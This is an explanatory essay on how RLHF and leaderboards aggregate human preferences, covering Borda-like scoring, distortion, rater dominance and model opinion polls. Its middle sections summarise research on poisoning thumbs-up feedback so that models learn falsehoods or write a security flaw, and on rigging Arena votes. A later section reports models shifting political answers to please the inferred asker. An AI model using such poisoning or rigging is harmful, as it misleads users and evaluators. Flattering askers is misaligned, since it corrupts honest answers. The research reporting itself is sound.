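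### Why a single score works like a Borda count

Under the Borda count, an option gets a point each time a voter ranks it above another option. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that Bradley–Terry scores rank answers in the same order as Borda counts do, however much the raters disagree. The proof assumes that the developer has unlimited data, samples pairs of answers evenly, and lets the reward model give any answer any score.

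To improve the fit, training raises an answer's score when the answer wins more often than the score predicts and lowers it when the answer wins less often. The fitting stops when each answer's predicted wins, averaged over its rivals, equal its actual wins. Since a higher score always means more predicted wins, the answer with the best average record must end up with the highest score.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green.

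| Comparison | Votes | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Blue against red | 3 to 2 | Blue 3, red 2 |
| Blue against green | 3 to 2 | Blue 3, green 2 |
| Red against green | 5 to 0 | Red 5, green 0 |

Red wins the Borda count with 7 points, ahead of blue with 6 and green with 2. Yet three in five people rank blue first, which makes it the Condorcet winner, the option that beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote.

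If green's score is set at 0, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 1.55 for red and 1.24 for blue. These scores predict that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do. No set of single scores could match all three results. Blue would need a higher score than red to match the majority who prefer it, but then it would also have to beat green by more than red does, and it doesn't. The fit comes closer to red's unanimous win over green by predicting the wrong winner between red and blue.

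Reinforcement learning can then magnify a small gap. In the standard mathematical treatment, training multiplies each answer's original probability by an amount that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to say red or blue, and red scores slightly higher. With gentle training, the model might say red 1.4 times as often as blue, but with ten times the training strength, it would do so about 21 times as often. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, describes how strong training can concentrate a model on a few high-scoring answers even when the scores would support more variety.

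### The case for red, and against it

Red can be defended because everyone ranks it first or second, while two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over those with narrower but stronger support. For a model that serves everybody, an answer that nobody minds may be better than one that pleases 60% of people and annoys the rest. Critics usually object that the method favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

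Another complaint is that the result depends on green, which is nobody's first choice. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two. Many theorists therefore want a group's ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two, a condition from Arrow's theorem. Maskin (2025), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, argues that this condition is too strict because it prevents voting rules from reflecting how strongly people feel. The two people who put green between red and blue may well care more about the difference between them than the three who rank blue and red side by side. Maskin proved that if the condition is relaxed just enough to allow for strength of feeling, the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies both it and several other axioms that nearly all voting rules meet. His proof relied on having infinitely many voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025)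 extended the result to finite populations in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*.

The argument works better for colours than for a chatbot's answers, because a chatbot often produces several versions of the same answer. In the earlier example of the user struggling with a loss, suppose blue is the religious reply, red is a secular one, and green is the same secular reply in clumsier words. Everyone prefers red to green, but that preference has nothing to do with how strongly anyone feels about religion. Including green still gives red five extra points, which make it win. Such cases are probably common, since Zhang and colleagues found that a model's answers tend to be alike.

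Halpern and colleagues describe a partial remedy that gives less weight to answers with close neighbours. Someone has to decide how to measure closeness, and the method's guarantee holds only if people barely distinguish between near-copies. In this example, red would still win narrowly even if blue had half the total weight and red and green had a quarter each, because all five people noticed the clumsy wording.

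Seemingly minor decisions about how to collect and process labels can also change the winner. If the developer shows raters red against blue far more often than the other pairs, blue gets the higher score. Blue also wins if the developer asks all five people about every pair and keeps only the majority's choice, because blue then wins two contests, red one and green none. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects reduce their labels to majority votes in this way and treat the lost detail as noise. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the training objective acts as a voting rule whether or not its designers have thought about it as one.

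### What pairwise totals hide

The totals also don't show whether the same people lose from one comparison to the next. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank them from a down to f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. A second population consists of ten equal-sized groups, each with its own mixed ranking. Half of these users like a best, 30% like b best, and 20% like c best.

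In both populations, the model earlier in the alphabet wins every pairing by 60% to 40%. The Bradley–Terry formula therefore produces the same ranking for both, with a, b and c on top. If users try the top three models, everyone in the mixed population finds their favourite, but 40% of users in the divided population find only the three models they like least. Moving f into the top three would give those users their favourite, but no one could tell that from the totals.

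Haghtalab and colleagues test for this problem with a standard called local stability. A list of the top k models is locally stable if, for each model left off the list, at most 1/k of users prefer it to every model on the list. The divided population's top-three list fails because 40% of users prefer f to all three models, which exceeds the limit of one third.

To find out whether Arena's method could fail in this way, the researchers took votes released by LMArena and kept the 20 highest-ranked models. They ranked these models separately for each of the 20 largest prompt categories, then simulated users whose rankings varied around the ranking for one category. When users stayed close to their category's ranking, the Bradley–Terry top four and top five both failed the test. With moderate variation, only the top five failed. With wide variation, every list passed because users no longer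 formed large groups with similar tastes.

When the top five fail, more than a fifth of the simulated users prefer one excluded model to all five. The researchers constructed these users from category averages, so real Arena visitors may be more or less divided. The simulated groups also differed in what they asked about, which doesn't mean they differed in their values.

The researchers' own ranking method passed in every simulation. It looks for users whom the list doesn't yet serve well and adds models for them. This requires showing the same person several comparisons and choosing each pair based on their earlier answers, so LMArena couldn't simply apply the method to its existing votes. The mathematical guarantee is also very loose. For a list of 20 models, it permits any degree of failure, so the evidence for the method at that length comes from the simulations.

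### How much benefit does training lose?

Vote totals also leave out how much each person stands to gain. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather read about topics other than the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users gain slightly, while low-income students miss information they need to afford college.

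In an invented example, 80 of 100 students have high incomes. Each of them gains 0.1 from essay tips and nothing from a reply about the grant. Each of the other 20 gains 1 from the grant reply and nothing from the tips. The average benefit is 0.2 for the grant reply and 0.08 for the tips. But if every student picks the reply that helps her more, the tips win by 80 votes to 20.

Researchers measure this kind of loss as distortion, the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit obtained. Here it is 0.2 / 0.08, or 2.5. A distortion of 1 means nothing was lost. A method's distortion usually means its highest value across all possible populations.

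*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) makes the more hopeful assumption that each person's choices follow her own Bradley–Terry formula, so someone with little at stake often picks the reply that is less useful to her. The parameter β sets how sharply choices respond to differences in benefit. If β is 5, a high-income student picks the essay tips only 62% of the time, while a low-income student picks the grant reply more than 99% of the time. The tips' share of the vote falls from 80% to almost exactly 50%.

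A tie is fairer than a landslide, but it still doesn't show that one reply has 2.5 times the average benefit of the other. The low-income students gain ten times as much as the high-income students, but their choices are only about four times as far from 50–50. There are four times as many high-income students, so the two groups cancel out. Gölz and colleagues used a similar case to prove that no method can avoid some distortion if it has only one comparison from each person, however many people take part. The minimum distortion is about β/2, or 2.5 when β is 5.

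| Method | Worst case if the model can change freely | Worst case if it must stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF | Between about β and β²/4 | Grows exponentially with β, or has no limit |

Nash learning, explained below, trains a model directly on head-to-head results. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. The last column matters because developers usually penalise a model for writing responses very different from those it wrote before RLHF.

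The exponential result comes from an extreme example with three answers, A, B and C. Nearly everyone benefits greatly from C, slightly from A and not at all from B, while a tiny minority benefits only from B. Raters see C so often that they compare A and B almost entirely with C. Both usually lose, but the minority's votes give B slightly more wins, so RLHF scores B above A. This error matters because the original model almost never writes C, and the penalty keeps the new one from writing it much more often. The new model therefore chooses between A and B, and picks B, which is useless to nearly everyone.

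*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, is more favourable to RLHF. Haghtalab is also an author. The paper shows that the exponential loss depends on a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the original model tends to write. In a representative case, distortion grows roughly in proportion to β × B, where B is a limit on the logarithm of the mismatch. For example, B is about 3 if no answer is more than 20 times as common among the comparisons as in the model's own writing. Without any mismatch, RLHF does as well as the best possible method, up to a constant factor. The result applies to a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards. A plain-language summary of the paper describes the loss as "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme".

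The two papers are compatible, and developers have some control over whether the reply's condition is met. A company that collects fresh comparisons of its own model's answers should have little mismatch. The risk is greater when developers reuse old data or other people's reward models, as the Rufus-Air team did. Arena may also be at risk, because it deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often, and Gölz and colleagues found that its type of ranking is very sensitive to which models are compared with each other.

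These results rest on strong assumptions about people. The 2025 analysis treats raters as a random sample of users, puts everyone's benefits on a common scale from 0 to 1, and assumes that raters waver because the options differ little in benefit. Ghafouri and colleagues' work suggests that raters also waver for irrelevant reasons. But the results describe worst cases, so the typical loss could be much smaller.

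Even a method with no distortion would maximise only the average. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would prefer the first. A developer can't tell from one comparison per person which answer benefits people more equally. Two comparisons per person are enough, under fairly mild assumptions, because they reveal which preferences tend to be held by the same person. Developers would have to keep track of who made each choice.

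### What the alternatives need and what they sacrifice

The five people and their colours are a convenient test for other methods.

| Method | Result for the five people | What it needs | What it sacrifices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual Bradley–Terry score | Red | Pooled comparisons | Sometimes the majority's favourite |
| Maximal lottery | Blue every time | A prediction for each pair of answers | Any say for the minority when one answer beats all others |
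| Rule built to satisfy voting axioms | Blue | The majority's choice on each pair, and any unanimous choices | The size of each majority |
| Separate scores for groups | Red for two people, blue for three | Group labels, or several choices per person | A common answer |
| Personalisation | Each person's favourite | Feedback from each user | A common answer, and exposure to other views |

A maximal lottery picks answers at random, using probabilities chosen so that no other set of probabilities would beat them on average in a majority vote. If one answer beats all the others, the lottery picks it every time. If the majorities form a cycle, so that no answer beats all the others, it divides the probability among several. Nash learning from human feedback approximates this by training a model to write answers that people would prefer to those from other versions of the same model. It replaces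 the reward model with a preference model, which compares two answers and predicts how many people would choose the first. The preference model can represent all three results in the colour example, which a single score for each answer can't.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries partly because exact copies of an answer don't affect the result, although Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies still can. The method is worse for minorities than the Borda count. The two people who rank blue last get blue every time, and would even if they were 49% of the population. It also doesn't help the 40% in the divided population, because it relies on the same pairwise totals.

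*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) starts with the guarantees that a good method should offer. One of the most basic is unanimity, which means that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should get the higher score. The Borda count guarantees this. But a working reward model calculates all its scores from features of the text, so they can't be set independently. The paper proves that a simple reward model of this kind can violate unanimity.

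A reward model might have only two weights, one for length and one for clarity. If raters compare many long answers with short ones and mostly choose the long ones, length gets nearly all the weight. The model can then give a lower score to an answer that everyone prefers because it is slightly clearer than an almost identical one, just because it is a few words shorter. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain that common comparisons, and those between very different answers, can dominate the fit. They found that more flexible formulas, including small neural networks, can fail too. Simple reward models did satisfy unanimity, meaning they gave the higher score to the answer everyone prefers, when the comparisons covered every kind of difference evenly, but real data won't be that even.

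Large groups of raters are rarely unanimous, so Hollender and Kraiczy think this failure matters more when a few written principles take the place of voters, as in constitutional AI. An answer could then be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still get the higher score. The proofs show that this failure is possible, but not how often it happens in large commercial reward models.

Ge and colleagues designed a rule that ranks answers by how many head-to-head majorities they win, as far as the scoring formula allows. The rule never overrides a unanimous choice, and it puts an answer first whenever a majority ranks it first. However, it treats a majority of 51% like one of 95%. It also requires the majority preference for every pair of answers, and data with only one labeller per comparison, like most of InstructGPT's, can't show that.

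Developers can avoid a compromise by training several reward models. They can train one for each demographic group, or for each group of people who make similar choices. Grouping by choices is probably better, because demographic labels often predict individual tastes poorly. Halpern and colleagues also describe a method that needs no groups and fits a small set of reward models so that, if 60% of people prefer one answer to another, about 60% of the reward models score it higher. But two very different populations can produce identical percentages, so these reward models may not correspond to real groups of people. Developers also have to decide how to use the reward models. They could show users several answers, write a consensus statement, let each user pick a viewpoint, or choose a reward model at random.

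Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a smaller change, in which one reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores. A wide range indicates that people disagree, or that they were judging different things. They tested this on Anthropic's 2022 data, which combined judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness. Their reward model detected the conflict without labels showing which judgements were which. Penalising answers with a wide range made the model much less likely to favour harmful replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The same penalty could also lower the score of any answer that divides people, including a harmless one that only some of them like.

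Personalisation goes furthest, adjusting the score to each user. Since few users give enough feedback to train their own reward model, developers typically describe each person as a mixture of a few common tastes and estimate the mixture from a handful of choices. The gains may be modest, as they were for the returning PRISM participants. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can reinforce what users already believe, and they note calls to limit it. A personal score also leaves out other people the answer affects. If a user asks for help with a cruel message to his former girlfriend, his feedback can show whether he liked the draft, but the score doesn't count her preferences.

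## Who has more influence over the data than others?

The busiest raters can dominate the data even when the pool of raters is representative. People may also vote dishonestly to get the result they want, companies may train on votes from a leaderboard they compete on, and developers decide what to ask and how much each answer counts. Evidence from real systems indicates that developers and competing companies have influence. The figures on dominant raters also come from real projects, but they date from 2022. The evidence that outsiders can manipulate feedback comes from experiments and simulations.

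### Busy raters and surprising votes

According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic gave equal weight to every comparison it kept for its 2022 assistant. The 20 or so workers who supplied most of the early data therefore had most of the influence. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to try to provoke harmful answers. About 50 of them made around 80% of the attempts, so on average each of those 50 contributed about 20 times as much as each of the others. Data split this unevenly reflect the whole group's average preferences no more reliably than equal contributions from about 77 people would.

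Volunteers' contributions can be just as uneven. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that a small group supplies a disproportionate share of the ratings in Community Notes, the system in which users of X add context to misleading posts. We don't know whether AI developers' current data are as concentrated.

When a few raters supply a large share of the labels, they distort the data only if they judge differently from the rest. A developer can guard against this by giving each person the same total weight. If one rater labels 1,000 comparisons and another labels 10, each of the second rater's labels then counts 100 times as much as each of the first's. The drawback is that the second rater's careless mistakes also count 100 times as much.

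A single vote can also have unusual influence if its result is surprising. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing as few as two votes from a set of 57,477 would change the top model on Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. In those two votes, the second-placed model, a version of GPT-4, lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a result moves a model's score in proportion to how unexpected it is. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score 19 times as much as a win raises it.

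This fragility does not require anyone to have voted in bad faith, and removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. Close contests are often this fragile. Removing 17 of nearly 110,000 games changed the top team in a ranking based on NBA results. MT-bench, for which experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, was much less fragile, since changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. But MT-bench compares only six models, so wider gaps between them may explain some of the difference.

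### Rigged votes and poisoned feedback

Someone rigging a leaderboard can add votes but can't delete other people's, so they need more than two votes to change the ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that an attacker could recognise most of Arena's unnamed models from their answers with more than 95% accuracy. It then simulated rigging on records of about 1.7 million real votes. Moving the second-placed model to first took 696 rigged votes, and moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. Lifting the bottom model four places took only 381. The attacker has to wait for the right model to appear, so casting the 696 votes would take about 45,000 conversations.

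*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient way to raise a model's rank, which includes voting on matchups between other models. This works because the Bradley–Terry formula fits all the scores together, so a vote between two models can slightly change the rank of a third. In simulations, a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's position. In one case, rigging raised a small Microsoft model by 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary votes raised it by one.

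The first team estimated that its attack would cost only about $440 if a site had no defences. Arena already had bot protection and limits on how fast people can vote, among other defences, and was adding logins. These measures force a cheat to maintain many accounts. Software that looks for odd voting patterns caught crude cheats but missed those who otherwise voted like everyone else. The researchers could catch these too if Arena published slightly altered scores, but that made the public ranking less accurate. They concluded that defences can make rigging much more expensive but can't stop someone rich enough to hire many real people. As of January 2025, Arena's developers knew of no attempts to rig the leaderboard, though some may have gone unnoticed.

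Malicious users can also influence the data through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user could teach a model falsehoods using only prompts and ratings. They mixed malicious feedback with ordinary feedback and trained small open models on the result. A hundred malicious examples promoting false financial news had a statistically significant effect. Even among 10,000 ordinary examples, malicious feedback raised the rate at which the model chose the false headline in a multiple-choice test from 34% to 73%.

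The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. When half of the 10,000 examples in a preliminary test were malicious, the model produced the planted falsehood in 16% of its answers. Computer code was an exception. With 200 malicious examples among 2,000, the model wrote a particular security flaw into 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does than to teach it a new "fact".

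They also think that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share of the data. If so, a large company's volume of feedback would offer little protection. But they tested this only up to 100 ordinary examples for each malicious one, and they couldn't test the safeguards that commercial developers may use.

### What a rater gains by exaggerating

A rater may misreport her preferences without malice, just to get more say. Suppose five raters each choose a number from 0 to 100 for how blunt a model should be, and the developer uses the average. Four of them answer 40, 40, 50 and 50. The fifth wants 60, and if she says so, the average is 48. If she says 100, the average rises to 56, much closer to what she wants. If the others respond by exaggerating in the opposite direction, the answers no longer show what anyone wants.

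Using the median, the middle answer, removes the temptation here. The median is 50 whether she says 60 or 100.

Raters who compare answers in pairs can't exaggerate a score, but they can still misreport which one they prefer. In an example adapted from *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025), one rater cares only about brevity and the other only about warmth. Answer A earns half a point for each quality, while answer B earns three-quarters of a point for brevity and nothing for warmth. If both raters are honest, A wins by 1 point to 0.75.

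If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth, for instance by picking the colder of two equally brief answers, she cancels out the second rater's real preference. Only brevity then counts, and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The first rater's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second rater's falls from 0.5 to zero.

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, one dishonest rater can make an existing RLHF method almost useless to the group. But a method that never lets a rater gain by lying may also serve the group poorly. With k raters, it may achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible average benefit, or 1% with 100 raters. The proof uses a voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either obey one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options.

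They compromise by estimating how much each rater values each quality, taking the median for each quality, and making cautious assumptions where there is little data. A rater can still gain by lying, but the limit on her gain halves if she labels four times as many comparisons. The loss to the group also shrinks as more raters take part, provided each labels enough comparisons. These guarantees assume that the value of an answer is a weighted sum of known features and that each rater's comparisons cover the full range of possible answers.

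A median can also fail to reflect the preferences of a minority with a lot at stake. In the earlier example of the college-admissions chatbot, 80 of 100 students gain nothing from information about grants, so the median value of that information is zero. The average is easier to manipulate, but it includes the value to the other 20 students.

All of this is theory, and it doesn't establish that paid raters exaggerate. Most have little reason to, since their pay doesn't depend on what the model learns.

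### Companies that compete for votes

Companies have a stronger motive, because a high rank on Arena is valuable publicity. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about 2 million Arena comparisons covering 243 models. They found that some companies had tested several unreleased versions of a model under disguised names and could then publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten, and no academic laboratory tested any. According to the paper's conference abstract, the company that tested 27 versions then made one model public, and it ranked second. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) points out that the Llama 4 model that did so well on Arena wasn't the one Meta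 released to the public.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of these models appeared in fewer comparisons than its rivals.

A company that picks the best of many scores benefits partly from luck. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high. To test this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. New votes gradually reduce the advantage from luck. But one version may also suit Arena's visitors better, perhaps because it uses more headings. That advantage lasts even if other people don't share the visitors' taste.

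The researchers' other main complaint was about access to data. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. On some days, a single model from one of these companies appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. A company that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt sent to it, so more appearances give it more data. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this.

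| Criticism | LMArena's reply | How well the reply holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Only favoured companies could run many private tests | The rules have been public since March 2024, and any developer may test as many versions as Arena has room for; Cohere tested nine | Partly: LMArena also promised to state this right explicitly, so some developers may not have known about it |
| Testing ten versions adds about 100 points | That comes from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores; the real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it fades | Well, as far as luck is concerned; the paper also gives a conflicting figure of 50 points for 20 versions |
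| Identical models got different scores | The margins of error overlap | Well, but a company that published only the higher score would still gain |
| Fully open models got under 9% of the data | Open models account for 40.9%, once models such as Llama and Gemma are included | The two sides count different things: the paper's own figures for both kinds of open model add up to 38.6% |
| Training on Arena data can improve results by 112% | The test used 500 fixed questions and a model judge, not Arena's voters | Well: the gain on Arena itself is unproven |
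| Some companies' models appear far more often | Arena shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience | LMArena is defending the imbalance, not denying it |

Willison complained that LMArena's first replies had avoided the question of companies hiding their worse scores. In its fuller response, LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, its score would be marked as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The new votes correct for a lucky score, but a company can still choose the version that best suits Arena's visitors, and a company that tests exactly ten versions avoids the label. LMArena didn't agree to the researchers' first recommendation, which was to publish the hidden scores.

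Some people would rather rank models by how much paying customers use them, as the service OpenRouter does. Willison notes that a single large customer could then shift the ranking by switching models.

### The developer's choices

A developer can have more influence than any rater or voter, without cheating, by deciding which comparisons to keep and how to weight them. In its 2022 project, Anthropic dropped every comparison where a worker expressed only the weakest preference and treated the rest alike. A mild preference therefore counted either for nothing or as much as a strong one, depending on whether it fell below the cut-off.

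Anthropic's researchers also decided how many comparisons to collect for each purpose. They ended up with about 118,000 on helpfulness and 44,000 on harm. A worker who thought safety mattered more than helpfulness could express this within a comparison but couldn't change the ratio. In the conversations about harm, the researchers had workers continue with the more harmful answer. They later concluded that this made it difficult to train a model to be both helpful and harmless.

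Developers can also choose which raters to ignore. Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out inconsistent raters, and their results suggest that this choice can change which requests a majority considers harmful.

When a developer combines several reward signals, a small change in their weights can change which answer scores higher. Suppose paid raters' judgements give answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, while users' feedback gives A 0 and B 3. With 80% of the weight on the raters, A wins by 1.6 to 1.4. With 70%, B wins by 1.6 to 1.4, even though the raters' and users' scores are the same. OpenAI made a change of this general kind when it added thumbs ratings to the reward signals for GPT-4o.

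Outsiders can rarely examine such decisions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that nobody outside the companies can check whether a model behaves as the instructions to its raters specified, because the companies keep this work private. If a model is too cautious, for example, the public can't tell whether the raters wanted caution, the instructions required it, or the developer gave it extra weight afterwards.

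## Whose opinions do trained models end up closest to?

People outside the AI companies can't inspect the training data, but they can give the finished model an opinion poll. Researchers can measure fairly well how closely its answers resemble those of a particular group, such as liberal graduates, but a close resemblance is weak evidence that the raters belonged to that group.

### Putting a poll to a model

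*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach that later research on this question followed. The researchers built a dataset, OpinionQA, from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans, on subjects from guns to personal relationships. Pew's data included the answers of the whole sample and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats, widowed people and those aged 65 and over.

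They put each question to a model and recorded the probability it gave to each option. They then compared these probabilities with the shares of each group that had chosen each option. Because the options usually run in order, for example from "A great deal" to "Not at all", they used the Wasserstein distance, which counts how much probability has to move, and how many steps, to turn one set of answers into the other. For a question with N options,

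similarity = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

Suppose a question has four options and everyone in a group picks the first. A model that puts all its probability on the second option is one step away and scores 0.67, while a model that puts it all on the fourth is three steps away and scores 0. The overall score is the average across all questions.

The measure penalises certainty when people are divided. If 60% of a group pick the first option and 40% pick the last, a model that is certain of the first scores 0.6, even though that is the group's favourite. A model that gives each of those options a 50% probability scores 0.9.

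### The shift after feedback training

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Those that had only gone through pre-training were closest to people who were politically moderate, Protestant or Catholic, and on lower incomes. The OpenAI models that had also learned from human feedback were closest to people who were liberal, well educated and well paid. Two OpenAI models illustrate the change:

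| Group | davinci (pre-training only) | text-davinci-003 (human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The feedback-trained model was farther from every group in the table than the base model was. It ended up closest to liberals because it moved away from them less than from other groups. Much of the added distance probably comes from the model's certainty, since it typically gave one option a probability above 99%. Most liberals approved of Joe Biden, but the model gave that answer almost every time, so it reproduced none of the disagreement among them. The gaps between groups were modest. The difference of 0.06 between liberals and the very conservative is about a fifth of one step on a four-option question. On religion,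 the model was closer to conservatives.

The pattern seemed to fit what OpenAI had published about its InstructGPT labellers, who were mostly young graduates. Almost none were over 65, and the models matched that age group poorly. But Santurkar and colleagues warned that they couldn't infer who the raters were, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed the data or the workers behind its commercial models. Their own results also call for caution, because models that had only been pre-trained, without any rater feedback, matched people over 65 poorly too. And AI21's feedback-trained model resembled much the same groups as the models without feedback training did.

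### Opinions inside the reward model

A reward model learns directly from preference data, so its scores should be better evidence of raters' views than a finished chatbot's answers. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven openly available reward models, mostly in 2024. Elle paired each OpinionQA question with each possible answer, had each model score the pairs, and converted the scores into percentages.

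The seven reward models ranked the groups in a similar order. They best matched people from the American South, people with little formal education and those earning under $30,000. They were farther from some religious groups and from people at the political extremes. This ranking is nearly the reverse of what Santurkar and colleagues found for OpenAI's feedback-trained models, and closer to what they found for models that had only been pre-trained. Perhaps the reward models kept opinions from the language models they were built on. The ranking may also partly reflect how the match is calculated, because a reward model that scores all the answers about equally gives them nearly equal percentages, which makes it look closest to whichever group is most divided.

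Elle also tested for stereotypes and found that the reward models did not share a set of them, although they did share a ranking of groups. In one item, a Christian and a Muslim both run from a bombing, and the reward model scores three answers about who planted the bomb: the Muslim, the Christian or unknown. Two of the reward models, Beaver and DeBERTa, tended to favour stereotyped answers on items like this. Two others tended to favour "unknown", even though some versions of the items give the answer, for instance by adding that the Christian confessed. In a second test, UltraRM consistently scored stereotyped sentences above their opposites, while several other reward models had no clear preference.

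Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group, such as women, barely changed the results. Most reward models matched the group better without the instruction, and two became more likely to reward stereotypes with it.

*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine reward models on pairs of chatbot answers rated by PRISM participants, rather than on polls. It measured how often each model gave the higher score to the answer the participant preferred. The gap between the religious groups with the highest and lowest agreement was 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the reward model. The gap was 3 to 8 points for location, 4 to 8 for ethnicity and 1 to 6 for gender.

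Li and colleagues suggest that developers hire labellers unevenly across regions, but they had no data on the labellers to test this. Chance could also explain part of the gap between religious groups, because religion has more categories than gender, some of them small, and the gap between the two extremes tends to grow with the number of categories. But chance can't explain everything, since the differences by location were statistically significant for eight of the nine reward models. PRISM participants also wrote their own prompts, so some groups may have had to choose between answers that were harder to tell apart. Preference data probably matters as well, since two reward models with the same base model but different preference data had religious gaps of 14.9 and 9.9 points.

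### What newer models answer, and to whom

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, repeated the Pew comparison with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six still leaned left and were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57 to 63% of 1,540 questions. The researchers then took the 500 most partisan questions and changed only who was asking.

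| Who asks the question | Share of questions on which models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that the models assume an academic is asking and give the answer they expect an academic to want. When asked who was behind a question that didn't identify the asker, the models nearly always named a researcher, a pollster or an academic. In 75% of replies about the most partisan questions, they picked the Democratic answer as the one this person wanted to hear. The researchers acknowledge that models' accounts of themselves are unreliable. But telling the models that a university researcher was asking barely changed their answers, as one would expect if they had already assumed it.

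This makes it harder to infer raters' opinions from a model's answers. Some raters reward agreement, as Arena's voters did on moral questions. If conservative raters trained a model to agree with people, it might still give liberal answers to someone who seemed liberal. Researchers who polled the model would then learn that its raters liked agreement, but almost nothing about their politics.

### Do multiple-choice answers predict anything else?

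Few people ask a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree". In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that places people on two political scales. When the models weren't ordered to choose, even the one that chose most often failed to pick an option about a quarter of the time, and five models picked an option for at most one statement. Instead, the models often gave arguments for both sides.

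Small differences in wording also affected the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten wordings, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements. Its position on the quiz's map moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, though it always stayed in the left-libertarian quarter. Letting the models answer in their own words changed the results again.

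The answer also depends on how researchers measure it. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, used questions from the World Values Survey and got different results when models reasoned before answering. Two common measures of distance were only weakly correlated, so teams using different measures could disagree about which model is closest to a given public.

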